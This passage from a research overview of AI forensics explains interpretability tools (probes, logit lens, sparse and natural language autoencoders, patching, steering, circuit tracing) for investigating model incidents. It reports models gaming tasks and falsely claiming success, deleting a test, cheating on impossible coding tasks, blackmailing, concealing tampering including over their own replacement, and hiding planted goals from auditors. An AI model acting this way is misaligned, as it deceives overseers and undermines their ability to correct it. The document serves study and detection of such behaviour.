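If the model used a live service, another language model can invent plausible responses, as the simulator did in AISI's study of Mythos 5. Comparing edited and unedited reruns is still fair as long as both use the same simulator. But the simulator may omit the detail that caused the original behaviour, or reveal that the scenario is artificial. If the unedited reruns rarely reproduce the behaviour, the investigator cannot tell whether the original was a rare random outcome or the reconstruction lacks something important. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes earlier work on autonomous agents that treats this randomness as a fundamental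 limit on reconstructing what happened.

Rare behaviour is hard to study even with complete records. In *Why do models task game*, a follow-up on models that make unfinished work look finished, DeepSeek v4 Pro has to speed up a web dashboard without changing how it looks. In 2 of 77 runs, it reached the target by spoiling the display, noticed that the automatic checks would not catch this, and submitted the work as a success. At that rate, a thousand full runs would yield about 26 examples. Restarting one of the dishonest runs from a late point can produce many more, but the results then apply to a model that is already well on its way to the decision.

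### Whether there is a motive to find

Words such as "laziness" assume that a model has something like stable motives. Jack Lindsey, who studied introspection in Claude by inserting concepts into its activations, has raised several doubts about this. A model might represent a belief at one position in the text but not at another. One part of the network might drive an action while another represents it as wrong. The underlying language model might also influence the output in ways the assistant character it plays can't access. If a model resorts to blackmail, that may not mean the assistant is unethical in general.

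Singh and colleagues reply that by a motive they mean only a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. If Kimi is lazy in this sense, it will also take shortcuts in other tedious tasks and take fewer when the work is easy, and the label is wrong if it doesn't. Calling Kimi lazy makes no claim about its experience, or about the laziness residing in a single place in the network.

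By this definition, some proposed motives explain behaviour better than others. R1's wish for consistency passed such a test. When the reason for tampering was surveillance or R1's own replacement, R1 again concealed more for its earlier self than for a whistleblower. A general commitment to exposing wrongdoing was a weaker explanation of Kimi K2.5's disclosures. Aditya and Gerson kept the surveillance the same and varied who would receive the email. The disclosure rate was 88% for the company's board and 65% for new investors, but 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Kimi seems to have been protecting people who were about to make a financial decision.

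*Why do models task game* applies the same approach to misleading reports of success. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro misrepresented its work depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. A crude habit would not depend on all of these. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. This could reflect a general tendency to bluff, or differences in what the developers prioritised.

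The modest definition does not settle whether a model knew it was doing something wrong. DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes used rough calculations to convince itself that it might have succeeded. In other runs, it wrote only "Let me summarize what I've done" before giving a misleading report. The investigators could not tell how much such reports reflected an intention to deceive and how much they reflected a habit that happens to mislead. If Lindsey is right that different parts of a network can be inconsistent with each other, one part may have detected the failure while another produced the report. There may then be no single answer to whether the model knew, even if a simple motive predicts its behaviour.

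## Reading a model's internal activity

A rerun might show that a note about the refund test stops the deletions, but not what the note changed inside the network. Anyone with the model's weights can run the saved transcript through the model again and record its activations just before the delete command, but these are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Linear probes, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders are tools for interpreting the activations without changing them.

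### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations contain one particular piece of information. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the assistant took the refund test to be obsolete. The investigator collects several hundred other transcripts, half about obsolete tests and half about current ones, and records the activations *h* at the same layer and a comparable position in each. An algorithm then finds a weight for every number in *h*, plus a constant *b*, so that

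P(obsolete | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out close to 1 for the obsolete tests and close to 0 for the current ones. The term w · h means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding up the results. The investigator checks the probe on transcripts held back from the fitting, then applies it to the incident.

A weighted sum can do very little reasoning, so a probe that works has probably found something that was already in the activations, though it may not be what the investigator was looking for. If most of the transcripts about obsolete tests also mention an old date, the probe may detect old dates instead. It would still do well on the held-back transcripts, which have the same flaw, and then mislead the investigator about the incident. Investigators can also probe only for things that someone has collected examples of.

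### The logit lens and the seahorse emoji

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. At the end of the network, a model compares its final activations *h* with a stored list of numbers *u_i* for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the token's score is

z_i = u_i · h

and the scores determine the probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to activations from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, found that the resulting predictions make intuitive sense, so a reader can watch a prediction form from layer to layer.

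The method works less well on some models unless researchers modify its last step, because earlier layers may not store information in the form that the final layer uses. A common defence of the method is that the residual stream is linear, since each layer only adds to this running total. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* accepts that the updates are additive but argues that the stream is not linear in any sense that helps researchers much.

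An error from 2025 shows what the lens can contribute. Chatbots stated that a seahorse emoji existed, although there has never been one, and then produced other symbols in its place. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that both GPT-5 and Claude had trouble with the question, and took GPT-5's behaviour as a sign that the chatbot was very keen to find a definitive answer and unwilling to admit ignorance.

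Theia Vogel applied the logit lens to an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. In the later middle layers, the predictions included "sea" and "horse" along with the beginning of an emoji. The model seemed to be building a representation of a seahorse emoji, much as it would for an emoji that exists. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that the model builds something like "seahorse + emoji", but the output step has no token to match it.

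In a toy example, suppose the final activations are three numbers, (1, 1, 2), which stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji".

| Token | Stored numbers | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 16% |

A seahorse emoji with the numbers (1, 1, 1) would have scored 4, higher than any of the others. Because no such emoji exists, the model usually outputs a fish or a horse. That emoji then becomes part of the input, so the model can detect the error and output another, but the new one is no more likely to be right.

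In their replies, the chatbots describe the wrong symbol as a slip, as though the right one were available. According to Huang, there was no right symbol, and the error can be explained without assuming that the chatbots are especially eager to please.

The lens does not explain why models believe that a seahorse emoji exists. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Vogel suggests that models may have learned this from the many people who believe it, or may have generalised from the other sea animals that do have emoji. Choosing between these explanations would require experiments on training data. A lens reading also does not prove that the "seahorse" representation caused the model to output a fish emoji. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* gives another explanation, in which the model splits the word into "sea" and "horse" and then follows a learned pattern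 of correcting itself. Changing the representation and observing the output would be a better test than reading it. The explanation for Llama also may not apply to GPT-5 or Claude, whose activations outsiders cannot record.

It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still make the mistake. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a comparison with six entries, dates from September 2025. Even a correct answer today would be little evidence about the mechanism, because a newer model's training data could have included descriptions of the error.

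### Sparse autoencoders

The logit lens can only express its readings as tokens, and "this test stands between me and the goal" is not a token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own vocabulary of features from a large collection of activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths *f*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

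f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices *W* and the constants *b* to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each activation with only a few of them. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Many of the resulting features respond to something people can name, whereas an autoencoder trained without the penalty could spread every concept over thousands of features that mean nothing individually.

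A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "deleting files". The label can be wrong if the feature responds to irreversible commands in general and the strongest examples all happened to involve files. An investigator who finds this feature active before the refund test disappears should therefore also look at texts that activate it more weakly. The SAE may also have no feature for the concept that matters, particularly if that concept was rare in its training texts.

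### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a short passage of English instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

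If the copies start without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of many text snippets, and fine-tuned both copies on these summaries. Reinforcement learning followed. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and those that lead to a closer reconstruction earn a higher reward. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to turn the descriptions back into activations. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

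FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict, which could look like deception about the tool's result. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph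 independently supported the early calculation.

NLAs can also pick up suspicions that a model does not write down, which matters when interpreting contrived tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, NLAs found signs of suspicion in 16% of cases, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Nobody can check a model's suspicions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested. These checks support comparisons between tests, but they do not show that the model was suspicious exactly 16% of the time. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower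 than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the researchers had read only 50 tokens from each long response.

They had to sample because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Covering a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and agent transcripts are often much longer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged the activations over a stretch of text and had the NLA describe the average. This helped reveal that a model internally represented the records it was writing as made up, because that signal was present throughout the invented passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the signal for the word was concentrated at the start of the reply.

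### What a good reconstruction proves

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a successful reconstruction shows that an NLA's text contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can do that too. Similarly, "the painting beside the fire exit on the second floor" is enough to find a painting but describes nothing in it. An experiment by Chalnev, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the objection some support. Descriptions from a similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

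Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B to test specific claims, changing one at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, even though the reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test often misses them. Still, the score seems to depend mostly on the gist and to drop very little when a detail is wrong.

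More worryingly, the two copies could develop a private code. This happened in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on small artificial models whose exact contents were known. The verbaliser used false wording that the reconstructor trained with it relied on, but that a separately trained reconstructor could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the exact wording carried little hidden information.

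Invented details are common. One description of Claude's activations included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased in NLAs for three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

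If an explanation mentions a jacket that isn't in the transcript, an investigator can catch the error by checking, but there is no such check for a claim that the model regarded a test as an obstacle. Among the claims that researchers can check, broad themes are right more often than specific details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. These patterns are a reasonable guide to judging claims about the model's reasoning, but nobody has shown that they hold there.

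### Why a readout is not yet a cause

Even if every tool indicates that the assistant's activations represented the refund test as obsolete, that representation might have played no part in the deletion. Models infer many things that could help to predict the next word, and most of them make no difference to a given action. For example, Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations helped to identify the native language of an essay's author, and that the same model did worse when given the essay itself. The activations evidently contained this information, but a model that has inferred that an author's first language is Thai will not necessarily answer differently.

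They also tested more directly whether NLAs can reveal what influenced a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the square was responsible. The researchers had already determined this with a rerun. Performance improved early in NLA training and then levelled off, and better NLA designs did not help, although they improved most other results. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

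An investigator can compare runs that continue from the same point. If the "obstacle" reading appears before most deletions and rarely when the model keeps the test, it is associated with the behaviour. But the reading and the deletion might have a common cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do. To show that the representation affects the behaviour, the investigator has to change the activations, through steering or activation patching, and measure the effect.

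### A game with a known answer

Investigators rarely know the true cause of a natural incident, so researchers test their tools on behaviours they have deliberately trained into a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this into an auditing game. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on made-up documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so. The auditors had to discover the model's hidden aim, which was to get high scores from reward models. The similar model that Shenoy and colleagues tested had the same aim.

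*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. But success depended heavily on access to the training data, and later work with automated auditors showed how this could make a tool look more useful than it is. The auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but not with one whose training data lacked the made-up documents. The first SAE may have worked largely as a search engine for those incriminating documents.

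Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an automated auditor, using an SAE and an NLA they had trained only on general text. Without access to the target's training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the NLA and in under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed individual habits such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's output sometimes mentioned the Oxford study.

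This is a real advantage, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also chose to read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and somebody investigating an unknown behaviour would not have earlier work to show them which layer to read.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

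Finding out which tools work in general requires testing them on more than one model. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives four models for each behaviour.

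An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
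| Writing the first words of the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated test program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the top three methods reads activations. Their advantage over ordinary chat depended on a helper model producing a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, all three did about as well as ordinary chat.

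Tools that read or changed activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse. The logit lens and SAEs helped little overall. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, did better and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

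Tools that found good evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that writes expected answers into its programs, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for the cheating. The SAE did help with another group of models, where its features led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator then found a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1.

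The investigator left some tools unused, and never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available without a helper. Other tools produced false leads, as when steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have. The success rates therefore depend on the skill of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as the quality of the tools, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same evidence.

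### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Planting a behaviour usually means fine-tuning a model on a large amount of text about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that this leaves marks even where the subject never comes up. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages the result:

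d_j = average over texts of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

The researchers read *d_j* with the logit lens and a related tool. They also added *d_j* to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With this addition, a model that had learned false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe.

In a test on 33 fine-tuned models, an automated investigator that had these readings and could send five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the readings, it identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. With the readings and no prompts, it identified the aim for 82%.

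Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can do slightly better by representing baking all the time. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data removed enough of the trace that the investigator usually failed, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A behaviour that emerges from such training would probably be much harder to find this way.

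In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They had an automated investigator look for surprising replies to prompts that came mostly from real users, then find causes by editing the prompts and rerunning them. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was given a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and wrongly treated the first number as the upper limit of the results in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the misleading names were a large part of the cause.

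Another model then predicted which edits would change a behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same with different predictors, more readings and prompts optimised overnight by another model. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the NLA's output in only 0.6% of cases.

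Karvonen and colleagues argue that a planted behaviour stands out because it adds something to the activations that is missing from the prompt. If the activations represent reward models while a chatbot writes a recipe, an auditor has an obvious lead. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name `max`. An investigator learns nothing new from a reading that mentions it, because dozens of other details are represented as well. Planted behaviours can be harder to investigate in one respect, because researchers often train models to hide them, while most natural errors involve no concealment.

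NLAs also seem less valuable as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues described to two older Claude models four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the ignored tool result. They left out the causes and asked for five guesses at each. For every behaviour, the first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause in at least 60% of attempts. These causes came from the published examples, however, and an NLA might be more useful for causes that are harder to guess.

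The prediction test used by Karvonen and colleagues covers only causes that someone can check by editing a prompt, and an investigator doesn't need a readout for those. Activation tools matter more when no clean edit exists, such as when a model may have acted on an unwritten suspicion that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for these cases too, since a tool that cannot identify a known cause deserves less trust when nobody can check its answer.

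## Changing internal activity and tracing circuits

Activation patching and steering are counterfactual reruns in which the investigator changes the model's activations, rather than the prompt, while the model runs. Both require access to the model's weights.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching overwrites some of the activations in one run with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

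*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the network holds the information that separates the two answers, an investigator needs three runs:

- In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and the software saves its activations.
- In the altered run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt.
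- In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the software replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The later layers then carry on from the copied numbers.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer. The result is often somewhere in between, so researchers compare scores. Let *d* be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Then

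share restored = (d_patched − d_altered) / (d_clean − d_altered)

Suppose *d* is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the altered run. Copying a middle-layer activation from the end of the landmark's name raises *d* from −3 to 3, which restores 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. This is enough to change the answer to "Paris", which becomes about 20 times as likely as the alternative. Copying the activation at "is" raises *d* only to −2.6, which restores 5%. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the information is at each stage.

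For the refund incident, an investigator could write two versions of the transcript that differ only in whether a comment calls the refund policy "current" or "retired". If the assistant deletes the test only in the "retired" version, *d* could be the score of the first token of the delete command minus the score of the first token of a message to the programmer. Patching would then show which activations carry the effect of that word. It would not reveal causes that both versions share, such as the permission to delete files.

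The direction of copying matters when a behaviour has more than one cause. Suppose that either of two components is enough to produce the deletion, like the two arsonists' matches. Copying either component from the run with a deletion into the run without one produces a deletion, so the investigator finds both. Copying either one in the opposite direction changes nothing, because the other component still produces the deletion. If the deletion needs both components, only the second direction reveals them, because replacing either one prevents the deletion.

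*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the conclusions drawn from activation patching can depend on the measure used and how the prompt is altered. It recommends replacing words with comparable ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other alterations push a model into abnormal states.

### Steering and the "desperate" pattern

Steering needs no second run, only a direction *v* that tracks some concept. The software adds a multiple of it to the activations:

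h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used steering to study harmful choices by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back to it and recorded the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion. To check that the patterns responded to more than emotional words, they gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, with only the dose differing between messages. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

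Some of the tests were coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one example, the "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. In the refund incident, two failed rewrites also came before the deletion, so a similar build-up of the "desperate" pattern could be one explanation for it.

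Steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone who read only that reasoning would have seen no sign of the cause.

The same two patterns affected blackmail, which an early, unreleased version of the model resorted to in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

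These experiments show that the "desperate" pattern can cause cheating, but not how much of the cheating it causes without steering. To measure that in the refund case, an investigator could restart the run after the second failure, hold the pattern at the strength it had before the failures, and see how far the deletion rate falls.

The names of the patterns are open to dispute, though the steering results do not depend on them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that human emotions lack the uniform neural signatures that Anthropic found in Claude. It also argues that emotions in living things reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's patterns only adjust its output. Anthropic says its results do not show whether the model feels anything.

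### A push that breaks the model

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can disrupt it, so a fall in bad behaviour may only mean that the model has stopped working. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a small independent study of the open model Gemma 3 12B, tested for this by grading whether the replies still made sense and by also steering in random directions.

| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Coherent replies |
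|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| Towards desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Towards calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

At strength 2, the push towards calm stopped the blackmail and left most replies coherent, while random pushes of the same size produced only nonsense, which is good evidence that the direction itself matters. With 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise from 67% to 80% could easily be chance, but the fall to 13% is less likely to be. There was no random control at strength 1.

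The study also found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted blackmail but hardly affected it. Given one run that went on to blackmail and one that didn't, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning scored the blackmail run higher about 74% of the time. Steering against the probed direction lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. Removing the direction from all 48 layers reduced blackmail to zero, but every reply was gibberish.

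The probed direction and the "desperate" direction were nevertheless similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction. The study used them at different layers and strengths, so one of them may have worked for reasons other than its emotional content. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a representation has no effect.

### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

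In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

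Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found emergent misalignment after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, among other things. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced emergent misalignment, although a reward is only a number and contains no examples of malice.

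To find the mechanism, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average strength before and after the fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned replies without making more than 10% of replies incoherent. Steering the misaligned models away from these features suppressed the bad behaviour.

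The most powerful feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their experiments. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character, because a stronger bad character makes those answers more likely. The character's other behaviour then appears in unrelated conversations. References to a "bad boy persona" in the chains of thought of some misaligned reasoning models fit this account.

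Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues obtained similar results with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering a single feature caused up to 62% of an aligned model's replies to be misaligned, and steering could return misaligned models almost to normal. They also found that the harmful fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

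These features may describe only a model that has already gone wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this concern by extracting a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing interventions on them with random controls. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes combining such fine-tuning with training that preserves this ability. If the assistant still turned villainous, a shift towards a bad character would be enough to explain the change without a loss of that ability.

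A single "evil" feature does not fully explain the behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. None of the fine-tuned models behaved exactly like a model steered with any one feature. Wang and colleagues also note that their investigation was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could reproduce it at will, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant change was likely to stand out.

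### Building an attribution graph

Patching and steering test a location or direction that researchers have already picked. An attribution graph helps them find candidates and shows how those candidates might be connected. Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 came from such a graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

They start with a replacement model. Besides attention, each layer of a language model usually has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position in the text. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a transcoder to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a step of the computation instead of only redescribing an activation.

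The researchers then fit the replacement to one prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, at their values from the original run. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

With the attention patterns fixed, the total input *h_t* to a feature *t* is a simple sum:

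h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

Here *a_s* is the strength of an earlier feature *s*, and *w_{s→t}* is the weight of the connection from *s* to *t*. Each product becomes an arrow in the graph. The words of the prompt and the error terms have arrows too.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that those entering each feature add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these values, the influence of every item on every other, over paths of any length, is

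B = A + A² + A³ + …

where *A²* covers paths with two steps, *A³* paths with three, and so on. Keeping only the items with the most influence on the output typically cuts their number tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the replacement model, so researchers test it in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a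 similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Why Claude makes up a paper

The researchers used the same method to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts about people. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, and it apologised without naming one. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Any question put to the assistant seemed to activate these features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them.

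In an example with invented numbers, a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the question format and 2 from the unfamiliar name. Its total input is 5, so it is active. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the feature receives 3 from the format and −4 from the "known" features. Its total input is −1, so it stays off and the model answers.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known" features on the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Underspecified".

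They then examined an error that occurred without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. Several of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which turned off the default refusal even though the model could not recall a paper he wrote.

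This explains why the model named a paper instead of saying it didn't know. It doesn't explain why the model chose that paper, though a well-known paper in Karpathy's field is an understandable guess. The account is also incomplete because activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

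In a related case from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, "I don't know" features strengthened when Claude played a preschool child, although the model could answer the question by default. An apparent gap in a model's knowledge can therefore be part of a role.

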